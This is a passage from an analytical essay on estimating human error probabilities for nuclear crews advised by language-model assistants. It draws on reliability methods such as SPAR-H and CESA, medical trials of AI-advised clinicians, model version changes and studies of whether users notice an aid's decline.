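Under ergonomics, a single judgement about the assistant moves the HEP tenfold, from 0.05 to about 0.50 (after SPAR-H's correction for three adverse factors). Analysts who agree that the assistant hinders the crew can also get different HEPs, depending on which factor they enter the hindrance under. Ergonomics gives 0.50, work processes gives 0.17, and complexity gives no increase because the task already has the worst rating. An analyst who thinks that the interface is poor and the crew untrained in using it could apply both multipliers of 10 and reach 0.91, perhaps counting one weakness twice.

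None of these values came from studies of crews with a conversational adviser. Skogstad and colleagues make this point about AI in general. They say that methods of this kind, if analysts keep using them, should ideally include new task types and context factors for AI. New factors would at least stop analysts from assigning the assistant to whichever existing category gives a convenient answer, but analysts would still need a source for the new multipliers.

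Applying old values to new technology is normal practice, but that doesn't make it accurate. Skogstad and colleagues note that several industries still use numbers from THERP, which dates from 1983 and was meant for the control rooms of that time.

### Counting outcomes instead of sentences

The main reply to the objection from openness is that a risk model can define failure without listing the assistant's possible answers. The human failure event is that the crew does not isolate steam generator B before it fills with water. Whatever the assistant answers, by the end of each session the crew has either isolated B in time or not. Two observers with a clock and a plant recording can agree on which happened without reading the conversation.

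This settles how to count a partly right answer. The crew that isolated A by mistake and then B in time has succeeded at this task. If the loss of A matters for the later cooldown, the analyst enters it as a separate event. The result depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* (Hildebrandt, 2026) gives an example for the same accident in which failure means failing to diagnose the rupture and enter the appropriate response path. Under that definition, a crew that opens the right procedure and then isolates only A has succeeded, even though B keeps filling. The paper is about software that assists analysts, not operators, but one of its rules applies equally well here: the analyst should set the action boundary, the success criterion and the exclusions before rating any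 conditions.

The analyst can also sort the advice by what it leads the crew to believe about the plant. For the tube rupture, three groups may be enough: advice that points to B, advice that points somewhere else, and sessions in which the crew gets nothing useful or does not ask. The HEP is then

HEP = P(helped) × P(fail if helped) + P(misled) × P(fail if misled) + P(neither) × P(fail if neither).

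For illustration, SPAR-H can supply the chances of failure: 0.05 with a good interface, 0.83 with a missing or misleading one, and 0.10 with no change. If the assistant helps in 45% of such emergencies, misleads in 5% and makes no difference in the other half, the result is

0.45 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.83 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.114.

With these three invented shares, the HEP is slightly higher than without the assistant. In this example, a helpful answer lowers the chance of failure by 0.05 and a misleading one raises it by 0.73, so one misleading answer cancels the benefit of about fifteen helpful ones. SPAR-H's multipliers may be wrong for this purpose, but the calculation shows what an experimenter would have to measure.

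The weak point is that the groups are not independent of the crew. A supervisor who wrongly suspects the gauge is more likely to ask about it, get an answer about gauges, and stay wrong. The failure rate after misleading advice therefore includes some crews that would have failed anyway. An experimenter can deal with this by comparing whole sessions with and without the assistant, but not by measuring the assistant's answers alone and combining them with a general estimate of how often people accept bad advice.

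Bye gives a reason to think that analysts can identify these failures with existing methods. He grants that digital controls and automation can create new failure modes, but to the question of whether AI adds any others, he answers "maybe not". In his view, the human role towards the technology is what matters, whatever software it contains. Most modern methods of human reliability analysis start from that role, so they should still apply.

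This argument is persuasive about the kinds of failure, since crews accepted wrong diagnoses, lost time and distrusted good instruments long before language models existed. It is less persuasive about the probabilities. Unlike a faulty alarm, an assistant can answer a doubtful operator with a plausible explanation, so the same failure may happen at a different rate. Skogstad and colleagues also caution that, although the role of supervising a machine fits many current analyses, analysts can easily be too optimistic about whether people will step in when they hardly ever need to.

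### Wrong actions that nobody listed

The reply works because the analyst has decided in advance which failure to count. Event trees mostly model whether a crew takes a required action. Advice can also lead a crew to take a wrong action, which is called an error of commission.

Suppose the assistant writes, "Pressure is recovering. You can stop the injection pumps now." Those pumps replace the water the reactor is losing. In a tube rupture the crew must eventually stop them because they keep the leak going, but stopping them too early can leave the core short of water. The same advice would be right half an hour later. Another assistant might suggest an action that is in no procedure, such as opening a relief valve on B to lower its water level, which would release radioactive water. A model with only the event "crew does not isolate B in time" cannot represent either action.

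Analysts had this problem long before conversational software. Reer (2008), in *Review of advances in human reliability analysis of errors of commission*, explains that guidelines then did not require comprehensive treatment of errors of commission because the methods were not good enough. To estimate the chance of a particular wrong action, an analyst needs to know what would make it look right, and small changes in the situation can alter that. Reer collects estimates from several countries, including four for stopping the injection pumps when the reactor is losing water.

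| Analysis | Probability of stopping injection |
|---|---|
| French plant studies of 1990, using simulator data and THERP | 0.000054 |
| Swiss pilot study, using THERP | 0.000064 |
| American ATHEANA example, broken pipe or vessel | 0.01 |
| American ATHEANA example, safety valve stuck open | 0.1 |

The highest value is almost 2,000 times the lowest. The plants and accidents differ, and the French and Swiss estimates include the chance that the crew notices its mistake, while the American example does not. Even so, much of the gap probably comes from differences in method. The low estimates assume ordinary conditions and mainly cover slips in following a procedure. ATHEANA analysts multiply the probability of a situation in which the wrong action seems sensible by the probability that the crew then takes that action.

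In a Japanese trial of ATHEANA, two tube-rupture cases had very different results only because their gauge failures had different probabilities. In one case, the crew wrongly stops the water supply to the steam generators after all four level gauges fail. In the other, after one of three gauges fails, the crew closes a relief valve that it needs for cooling. The trial used a probability of 0.5 for the wrong action in both cases. The gauge failures had probabilities of 0.0000167 and 0.088, so the results before any later correction were about 0.000008 and 0.044. For an advised crew, bad advice would take the place of the failed gauge. A plant can estimate how often gauges fail from its maintenance records, but it has no equivalent records for advice to stop the pumps too early.

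How an analyst classifies the mistake can matter as much as the data. In the extended version of CREAM, the basic probability is 0.2 for a faulty diagnosis and 0.01 for a decision error. Reer points out that when conditions leave both values unadjusted, the choice of label alone changes the result by a factor of 20, and that the method gives no explanation for the difference. If a crew stops the pumps on an assistant's advice, analysts could reasonably say either that the crew misunderstood the plant or that it made a poor decision to trust the assistant.

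Analysts can also search for these errors systematically. *A Procedure for the Analysis of Errors of Commission* (Julius et al., 1995) describes a search for moments when operators have to intervene and then for conditions that make a wrong intervention likely. The Commission Errors Search and Assessment method (CESA) starts with a catalogue of important actions that plant events require, and the analyst then searches for situations in which each would be wrong (Reer, Dang and Hirschberg, 2004, *The CESA method and its application in a plant-specific pilot study*). According to slides by Lloyd's Register, the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland developed CESA from about 1999 and tried it on three plants.

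CESA suits an assistant that draws on plant procedures. Stopping the injection pumps is in the procedures, so it would belong in the catalogue, and the search should find the period when it is dangerous. The analyst does not have to predict the sentence that prompts it. Opening B's relief valve to lower the water level might not be in the catalogue. Reer and colleagues acknowledge that their search covers only some types of commission error.

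CESA was slower to produce probabilities. The 2004 pilot study made preliminary estimates for four situations, ranging from 0.000064 to 0.012, and relied on THERP values because CESA had no quantification guidance yet. Reer concluded in 2008 that analysts had no set of working methods to choose from for errors of commission. The later module CESA-Q partly filled the gap. Podofillini and Dang, in *An Analysis of Recent Operational Events Involving Errors of Commission*, describe its two layers of factors, which its developers derived from 26 real events, and observe that inappropriate decisions often result from very specific combinations of factors. Most of the 26 events date from the 1990s, so an analyst has to extrapolate to use the module for an advised crew. Podofillini, Dang and colleagues (2013), in *A pilot study for errors of commission for a boiling water reactor*, still list finding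 these errors and estimating their probability as challenges.

The plant limits what can go wrong because, whatever the assistant writes, the crew can act only through the valves, pumps and switches it controls. An analyst can list these controls, but twenty valves that are each open or closed already allow over a million arrangements, before considering when the crew moves them. The analyst can group the arrangements by their effect, such as loss of injection or a release from B, and many bizarre suggestions will then fall into a familiar group.

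The estimate needs an allowance for failures that the search misses. MERMOS, a method from the French electricity company EDF, includes a residual probability of failure for situations that the analysts did not foresee. Reer counts this as an advantage over ATHEANA, whose examples suggest that whatever the search missed is negligible. Stating a residual is more honest than implying that it is zero, but MERMOS leaves its probabilities largely to the user's judgement. For an assistant that can improvise, the residual may be the largest part of the estimate, in which case the objection from openness applies to most of the number.

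### Restricting the questions and answers

A plant could limit the language model's text instead of estimating the effects of unlimited text, perhaps by confining the model's inputs and outputs as Bye argues for a controller. The crew could choose from ten fixed questions, such as "Which accident best fits the current readings?" Each answer would have to be one of eight: a tube rupture in steam generator A, B, C or D, one of three other accidents, or "cannot tell". The model would still read the procedures and the plant data, but software would reject any other output.

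There are then 80 combinations of question and answer. An analyst could run the assistant on a large sample of simulated plant states, count how often it gives each wrong answer, and observe what crews do with that answer. Wording no longer matters, and the earlier conversation doesn't either if the software starts afresh with every question. The task is countable again, but not completely, because the plant states still vary without limit. The sample therefore has to represent real emergencies, including those with false readings.

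Hildebrandt recommends similar discipline for analysts who use language models. He argues that retrieving the right document does not control what a model does with it, so each step should have required inputs, a fixed output format and conditions under which work must stop. If a necessary extract from a procedure is missing, the model must report the gap instead of filling it with something plausible. The equivalent in a control room would be for the assistant to answer "cannot tell". That answer is valuable only at the right times, because an assistant that gave it in every emergency would be useless even though it never misled anyone.

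These limits would reduce the assistant's usefulness most when gauges disagree or a fault fits no familiar pattern. Crews need an assistant most at such times, but the menu of ten questions is then least likely to include the right one. If the accident were not among the eight permitted answers, the assistant would either answer "cannot tell" or choose a wrong diagnosis from the list. A plant's operators might also reasonably ask whether they need a language model, since a conventional diagnostic program could give the same eight answers.

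A bare answer is also hard to check. Bye suggests that AI systems might explain the reasons behind a conclusion even though their inner workings remain obscure. If the screen shows only "tube rupture in A", the crew has little to check. If it adds that A's level is rising fastest, an operator can look at the gauge and see that this is false. But free-text explanations make the advice partly open-ended again, and a well-written reason may persuade a crew to accept a wrong label. The designer could limit explanations to a list of readings that support or contradict each diagnosis. This would keep most of their value for checking, but the crew could not ask about anything else.

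A plant could therefore offer fixed questions during an emergency and free conversation at an engineer's desk, where there is time to check the advice. The HEP for the emergency would then cover only the restricted assistant. But if the supervisor could open the unrestricted version in another window, the estimate might not describe the task the crew was doing.

Bye also suggests an assistant that mixes good and bad advice at random so that operators have to stay alert, which he calls a wild idea. Few plants would want that during an accident, but in a simulator an instructor can insert wrong answers at a known rate and count how often crews catch them, even when the conversation is otherwise unscripted.

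## Measured error rates among people advised by language models

Most of the direct evidence on errors after free-text advice comes from medicine, where clinics see thousands of patients and researchers can often check a diagnosis against a known answer. In some studies, researchers planted wrong answers in a language model's advice to see what doctors would do with them. Whether a study's results amount to error rates depends on what it counted as an error and whether it recorded when the advice was wrong.

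### Forty thousand clinic visits

In early 2025 Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, gave about half of its clinicians a tool called AI Consult. While a clinician fills in a patient's record, the tool sends the notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and then shows a green mark, a yellow bell that the clinician may open, or a red warning that the clinician must acknowledge. Each comes with a written reason and a suggested action. The tool is closer to the restricted assistant with fixed answers than to a free chat, because the clinician doesn't converse with it.

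In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 patient visits. Penda had randomly assigned clinicians within each clinic to work with or without a language-model tool, and 57 had the tool while 49 did not. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which visits had involved the tool, read the notes from 5,666 visits. They rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from one to five, and a rating of one or two counted as an error. In the main seven weeks, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The paper's figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%.

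The main weakness of these error rates is that doctors often disagreed about what counted as an error. When two doctors rated whether the diagnosis from the same visit was wrong, their kappa was 0.23, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. With about a third of diagnoses marked as errors, that means they agreed on roughly two visits in three, compared with 56% by chance. A human error probability (HEP) needs a failure that two observers would recognise alike, and these error rates do not have one. The reduction in errors is more trustworthy than the rates themselves, because the raters could not tell which clinicians had used the tool. But they judged written notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

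The effect depended on how Penda managed the tool. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower, which could have been chance. Clinicians left red warnings unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, whether or not they could see them. Penda then made the software faster, coached its staff and showed them how they compared with their peers, and the share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the warnings. The underlying model did not change. An earlier version, which clinicians had to open themselves, was used in only about 60% of visits.

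Clinicians also learned from the warnings. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see it and stayed level among the others. By the end, the first group would probably have made fewer errors than before even with the tool switched off. A plant that measured its unassisted error rate only once, before installing an assistant, therefore could not assume that rate stayed the same.

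Korom and colleagues do not classify each warning as right or wrong, so their results cannot be used to calculate an error rate after wrong advice. The closest figures are for visits grouped by the colour of the tool's last response on the diagnosis. Raters found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where that response was red and in 21% of those where it was green. These figures include visits in which the clinician could not see the colours, so they measure how well the model detected errors rather than how clinicians responded to it.

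A second trial at Penda, from April to July 2025, measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Bilal Mateen and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, which still used GPT-4o according to Michigan Public (2026). They enrolled 9,691 patients, and experts decided which of them had suffered a treatment failure within 14 days. ReachMD reports treatment failures in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it. If we ignore the grouping of patients by clinician, the data are compatible with the tool leading to between 0.4 percentage points fewer failures and 0.8 more. The NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which supported the trial, says that clinical decisions improved but short-term outcomes did not change significantly.

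Both results can be true, because many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician decides. A human failure event lies somewhere between these two definitions, because it depends on whether the crew acts in time, which neither the raters' marks nor the patients' recovery quite measures.

### Wrong advice on purpose

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers planted errors in a language model's advice so that they would know when it was wrong. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to check their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three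 of the six cases.

The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, while those given altered advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). On the first-choice diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%.

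The last figure averages the second group's scores on three sound cases and three with planted errors, so it does not imply a 24% error rate after wrong advice. The scores also include partial credit for the first-choice diagnosis, according to the trial's registration as MedPath reproduces it, so they are not counts of right answers. If these doctors did as well as the others on the sound cases, they scored about 62% on the cases with planted errors, because 62% and 90.5% average to 76%. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read a wrong answer was probably larger. The trial provides no unassisted baseline, because every doctor in it could use ChatGPT.

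A trial from June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used the same design with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. All the doctors saw planted errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a coloured light that summarised how three other language models rated the recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (1.4 to 13.9). Because the researchers planted the errors, the trial is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT-5.1 is wrong. But it suggests that the harm from a given wrong answer depends on what else is on the screen, so an analyst would have to include the display among the stated conditions of an HEP.

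Naturally occurring errors may be easier or harder to catch than planted ones. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model. General cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. They usually noticed the hallucinations, and made fewer errors overall with the model than without it. However, the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it excludes any hallucination they all missed. Measuring the rate of undetected errors would require someone outside the exercise who knows the right answer.

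### Error rates after right and after wrong advice

The experiment in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) comes close to providing the conditional rates needed for an HEP for advised people. Thirteen Spanish family doctors each saw 20 simulated patients by voice, with cases drawn from a pool of 40 that the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. In 140 consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened in and displayed possible diagnoses, brief reasons and questions to ask. In the other 120, it ran in the background without showing the doctor anything. The doctors could not use any other reference. The researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

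At the end of each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses. Three family doctors who did not know which consultations had been assisted compared these with the correct diagnosis. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.90, compared with 0.23 at Penda, largely because the researchers had fixed the correct diagnosis for each case in advance. At least one submitted diagnosis was correct in 75% of assisted consultations and 65% of unassisted ones, a statistically significant difference. The first diagnosis was correct in 56% and 51% respectively, an inconclusive difference. The first diagnosis is the better comparison for the tube rupture, because a crew cannot isolate three steam generators to find out which one is leaking.

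The paper reports how often the doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's, separately for right and wrong suggestions. Of the 79 correct first diagnoses with assistance, 73 matched a correct suggestion. That leaves six correct diagnoses in the 51 consultations where the assistant was wrong, assuming that two correct diagnoses of the same case always match. The same subtraction works for the unassisted consultations, because the assistant's hidden suggestions were recorded. The table shows how often the first diagnosis was wrong, with 95% confidence intervals.

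| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor saw the suggestion | 16 of 89: 18% (11–27%) | 45 of 51: 88% (77–94%) |
| Suggestion hidden | 26 of 73: 36% (26–47%) | 33 of 47: 70% (56–81%) |

These intervals treat every consultation as independent. In fact the same doctors and cases recur, so the true uncertainty is somewhat greater.

Doctors who saw a wrong suggestion failed in 88% of consultations. Doctors who never saw it failed in 70% of the same kind of consultation, and in 19 of those 47 they made the same mistake as the assistant. Showing the wrong suggestion therefore raised the error rate by about 18 percentage points. The top row alone, where the error rate is nearly five times as high after wrong advice as after right advice, overstates this effect because cases that mislead the model also tend to mislead doctors.

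Cusacovich and colleagues tested the narrower question of whether doctors gave the assistant's wrong diagnosis more often when they could see it. They did so in 57% of consultations when they could see it and 40% when they could not, but after adjustment the difference could still have been due to chance.

Right suggestions lowered the error rate by about 18 percentage points, so in this experiment one wrong suggestion cancelled the benefit of about one right one. In the earlier calculation with SPAR-H values, one misleading answer cancelled about fifteen helpful ones. Much of that difference comes from the error rates without advice. A crew with an HEP of 0.1 can improve by at most 10 percentage points but get worse by up to 90, whereas these doctors were wrong about half the time on their own. The experiment's exploratory results are consistent with this. Assistance raised the share with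 a correct diagnosis among the three by 44 percentage points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered that share by 8 points in the easiest quarter.

This measurement meets the tests for a meaningful HEP better than one might expect for free-text advice. The failure is well defined, and more consultations would change the numbers. But the set of occasions is narrow, limited to difficult cases, one assistant and 13 doctors, with no laboratory tests and no colleague to ask.

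### Industrial experiments

There is less evidence from industry, and the systems tested so far only partly resemble a language-model adviser. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) had 47 people run a simulated formaldehyde plant, some of them with an AI recommendation system. The system detected a disturbance and told the operator what to do, with specific values for the plant's current state. The researchers found that people performed better and had a lower workload with the system, but also saw signs that they might rely on it too much and lose track of the plant.

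The setting is much closer to a control room than a clinic is, but the adviser was not a language model, and operators could not question it in free text. It combined a dynamic influence diagram (a chart of causes, decisions and probabilities that experts had drawn up) with a program that had learned by trial and error on the simulated process. Abbas and colleagues also describe a 2012 experiment in which 32 graduate students used a support system to identify the right abnormal operating procedure for a nuclear plant. Errors fell by 25% and decisions took 25% less time. A 25% reduction in errors could mean a fall from 40% to 30% or from 4% to 3%, so the human error probability cannot be worked out from that figure alone.

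*Quantifying Safety-II in Aviation Maintenance* (Dela Peña, 2026) reports an error rate with a proper denominator, sign-off errors per 1,000 tasks, at an aircraft repair organisation that was introducing software to check its electronic logs. At first the software advised staff by flagging unclear or incomplete entries. Later it also prompted them to acknowledge messages and repeat instructions back. The error rate fell when the advice began and fell further when the prompts were added.

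The software mainly used word frequencies and logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, with a small neural language model as an option. It scored what people had written and did not answer questions or propose repairs. The organisation also introduced the changes one after another instead of assigning them at random, although Dela Peña adjusted for workload, season and the trend before the changes. The study is most useful for showing that a workplace can count errors per task during ordinary work. A nuclear plant could do the same for maintenance jobs on which an engineer had consulted an assistant. This would begin to measure the latent failures that may follow from advice outside the control room.

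The *Human Reliability Analysis* page of a working wiki on nuclear AI states, in a copy from April 2026, that no empirical data existed on nuclear operators' error rates with language-model advisers. The wiki is not a systematic survey, and it describes its own numbers as illustrative and unfit for a safety case. It treats following wrong advice, overriding right advice and accepting an invented fact as separate errors. The Spanish experiment provides figures for the first two among doctors, who gave the assistant's diagnosis in 57% of the consultations where it was wrong and failed to give it in 18% of those where it was right. Equivalent figures for nuclear operators would have to come from simulator studies, which the wiki treats as a precondition for credible estimates. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a conference paper from July, likewise describes direct evidence on AI-assisted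 nuclear regulatory review as limited. It concerns staff who review safety documents over months, so it doesn't settle what is known about operating crews.

### From the consulting room to the control room

The absolute error rates from medicine do not transfer to a nuclear crew. Doctors who face cases chosen for their difficulty, without tests or colleagues, are wrong about half the time even before an assistant advises them. A crew has written procedures, several trained people and instruments that keep giving readings after the first decision, so it may get a chance to correct a mistake, which the Spanish doctors did not have once they submitted their diagnoses.

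Procedures may also provide much of the benefit before a language model is introduced. Before Penda used any language model, it added conventional decision trees to its record system and worked on quality in other ways. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%. AI Consult then produced a further, smaller improvement in work the trees did not cover. A nuclear crew already has detailed procedures, so a language model would probably help it less in the situations those procedures cover. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* includes a similar caution about health systems where standards are already high.

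Training and experience protect people only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated and did not come from a language model, but there is no obvious reason why fluent text would be easier to resist. The doctors in Qazi's study had all taken a course in checking language-model output and still did worse when it contained planted errors, although without an untrained group we can't tell how much the course helped.

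The value of peer checks against a language model's errors remains unmeasured, because none of the medical trials tested a team with assigned roles and a duty to question each other. Stein cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that automation had failed to flag. A second operator who looks only at the gauges may well catch a mistake, but one who reads the same terminal sees the same wrong answer. The EMBRACE method multiplies an error probability by the chance that colleagues fail to catch the error, and an analyst should not estimate that chance from crews whose members had separate sources of information.

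The trials are also a poor guide to the effect of rare errors. In the planted-error trials, participants who received altered recommendations got wrong ones half the time. Dratsch and colleagues first showed their readers ten correct suggestions, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. If an assistant in a plant is right 99 times in 100, its users may stop checking, and the one wrong answer could do more harm than any planted error. Stein describes such learned carelessness as a known effect of reliable automation. An analyst therefore can't simply multiply the acceptance rate from a trial with many wrong answers by a low rate of wrong answers in service.

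The analyst cannot fill the gap by asking operators what they would do, either. In one series of cockpit studies that Stein reports, pilots said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, then did so in the simulator. Human reliability analysis normally includes interviews with crews and trainers, but these may be misleading about how operators would respond to a false alert.

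The assistant's own accuracy does not substitute for measurements of people either. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unassisted doctors. Doctors with access to the model therefore gained little of its advantage. In a later trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about treatment, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. Both trials awarded points for good reasoning, so neither gives a probability of failure.

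Relative effects are more likely to carry over than error rates. In the Spanish experiment, showing a correct suggestion multiplied the odds of a wrong first diagnosis by about 0.4, and showing a wrong one multiplied them by about 3.2. The values below apply these ratios to a crew with an unassisted HEP of 0.1. The ranges reflect only the number of consultations.

| Advice to the crew | HEP | 95% range |
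|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | assumed |
| Right | 0.04 | 0.02–0.08 |
| Wrong | 0.26 | 0.11–0.50 |

SPAR-H's multiplier for a missing or misleading interface gave 0.83, well above the range for wrong advice. This casts doubt on whether the multiplier suits an assistant, but it doesn't justify adopting 0.26. The calculation behind 0.26 assumes that crews respond to wrong advice as 13 Spanish doctors did, and that the assistant's mistakes fall on emergencies of ordinary difficulty. The doctors' results contradict the second assumption, because they did much worse on the cases that the assistant got wrong even when they could not see its suggestion. For a crew, these cases would be emergencies with false readings or unfamiliar faults, for which the unassisted HEP is already well above 0.1.

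A simulator study could replace these assumptions with observations if it saved the assistant's answers for the unassisted crews without showing them, as Cusacovich and colleagues did. For each run, the researchers would need to record whether the crew consulted the assistant, whether its answer was right, and whether the crew isolated the correct steam generator in time. Time matters more here than in the medical trials because a clinic can usually absorb a few extra minutes, while a crew with a filling steam generator may not be able to. The Spanish consultations took 11% longer with the assistant, and the typical visit at Penda took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

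## How long an estimate stays valid

A simulator study that saved the assistant's answers would give an error rate for crews who used one version of an assistant over a few months, but the plant needs a rate for next year. The objection from change is that the crews will by then have a different assistant and different habits, so the old sessions will no longer belong to the set of occasions that the human error probability (HEP) is meant to cover. If changes come faster than anyone can run trials, the estimate will always be out of date.

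### Parts that change in steps and habits that drift

The supplier may replace the language model. The plant's engineers may rewrite the instructions that go to the model with every question, such as to answer only from approved procedures. The software also retrieves passages for the model from a document store, which changes whenever someone revises a procedure.

Most language models stay the same until someone installs a new version, so a plant that controls its own software can record the date of each change. Skogstad and colleagues warn that an analysis of a learning system soon becomes outdated, but this applies to software that adjusts itself while in use.

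Reliance on the assistant changes more gradually. Skogstad and colleagues describe operators who remain formally in charge but check less as their trust grows, react more slowly and become less likely to take over. The old estimate doesn't stop applying on any particular day. People can also rely on an aid too little. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment in which 127 people made decisions with and without a diagnostic aid, and used it less efficiently when it was more useful. A better model therefore may not reduce the human error probability proportionally.

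### Six months of GPT-5.5

OpenAI launched GPT‑5.5 on 23 April 2026 (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*) and the next day added it to its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reported that OpenAI planned to withdraw the model from those three products on 14 October. OpenAI did so that day, 174 days after the launch, according to the copy of its release notes in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

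Access through the API did not change. In mid-November OpenAI had still not scheduled an API shutdown for GPT-5.5, and it promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. A plant whose assistant used the API could therefore normally expect to keep the model until at least May 2027. Some versions last more than two years. OpenAI will shut down the August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o in January 2027. Several of the clinical trials used GPT-4o, so their error rates will soon describe advice from a retired model.

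A model can also change while its name stays the same. In May 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant, the faster variant, in both ChatGPT and the API to make its answers easier to read and less often too long. The Decoder also reported the change in *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade*. Even a style update may matter, because a crew may accept a clearer answer more readily, whether or not it is right. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, the company updated that model for ordinary chats but not in Work or Codex, so one name referred to two models.

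Users may not know which model they are using. In *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, ShaggyBeats complained of finding out only from unexpectedly high usage that a GPT-5.5 setting now ran a different model. A single conversation can also span two models, because ChatGPT continues old chats on newer models, and OpenAI warns in *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* that the answers may differ. No plant should use a consumer chat service in its control room, but any plant that rents a model needs to know which version it is using.

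### What a hundred trials can show

After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit is the HEP at which such a run would have a probability of only 0.05. For small HEPs, the calculation that gave 299 trials for a limit of 0.01 reduces to

upper limit ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

Suppose a plant can run only 100 simulator sessions before the next version arrives, which is optimistic given that the Halden study had 14 crews. If no crew fails, the upper limit is 0.03. One failure raises it to about 0.047. Either result would be useful for the tube rupture, because both limits are below the unassisted baseline of 0.1. But if the assistant halved the HEP to 0.05, the plant would expect five failures in 100 sessions. The 95% interval would run from about 0.016 to 0.11, so the plant could not be confident that the assistant had helped. The intervals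 would be wider if the same few crews did all the sessions, because their results would not be independent.

Adding together the clean sessions from several versions limits only the average HEP over those versions, and the next emergency will involve only the latest. Three versions with 100 clean sessions each make 300, which supports an average HEP of 0.01. But if the first two versions never led to a failure and the third had an HEP of 0.03, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing 300 clean sessions.

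Pooling is therefore justified only if there is reason to think that the latest version is no worse than its predecessors. An analyst who is only partly convinced of this could give the older sessions less weight. If each older session counts as half, the 300 sessions count as 200 and the limit is 0.015. The weight is a judgement, but stating it lets other analysts dispute it.

### Whether users would notice a decline

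If operators noticed when an assistant got worse, they could stop using it before the old estimate did much harm. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed an experiment that tested whether people notice such a decline. Sixty people inspected images of smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an automated aid. They first learned how reliable the aid was, usually over 60 trials. In the next 100 trials, its reliability either stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without announcement. Participants checked its individual outputs and pressed a button if they thought it had become less reliable overall.

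The table shows the estimated loss, in percentage points, at which half of the participants would have pressed the button by a given trial.

| Trials so far | Aid initially 75% reliable | Aid initially 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 | 15.7 |
| 40 | 10.1 | 9.7 |
| 60 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| 80 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

The values for 20 trials are extrapolations, since no loss in the experiment exceeded 10 points. By the end, people needed a larger loss to report a decline in the aid that had started out better. The low threshold of 2.5 overstates how well people detected declines, because many pressed the button when nothing had changed. Tan and colleagues' fitted model implies that by trial 100 a typical participant would have reported a nonexistent decline 31% of the time with the 75% aid and 9% of the time with the 90% aid.

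These participants knew that a decline was possible, had little else to do and saw plenty of errors. A control-room crew would find a decline much harder to notice. If an assistant's accuracy fell from 99% to 98%, its error rate would double, but users would see only one extra error per 100 consultations. Even a statistician with a perfect record of which answers were wrong would need about 900 consultations for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Operators' impressions are therefore not enough to show that an estimate still holds.

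### The older dispute about software

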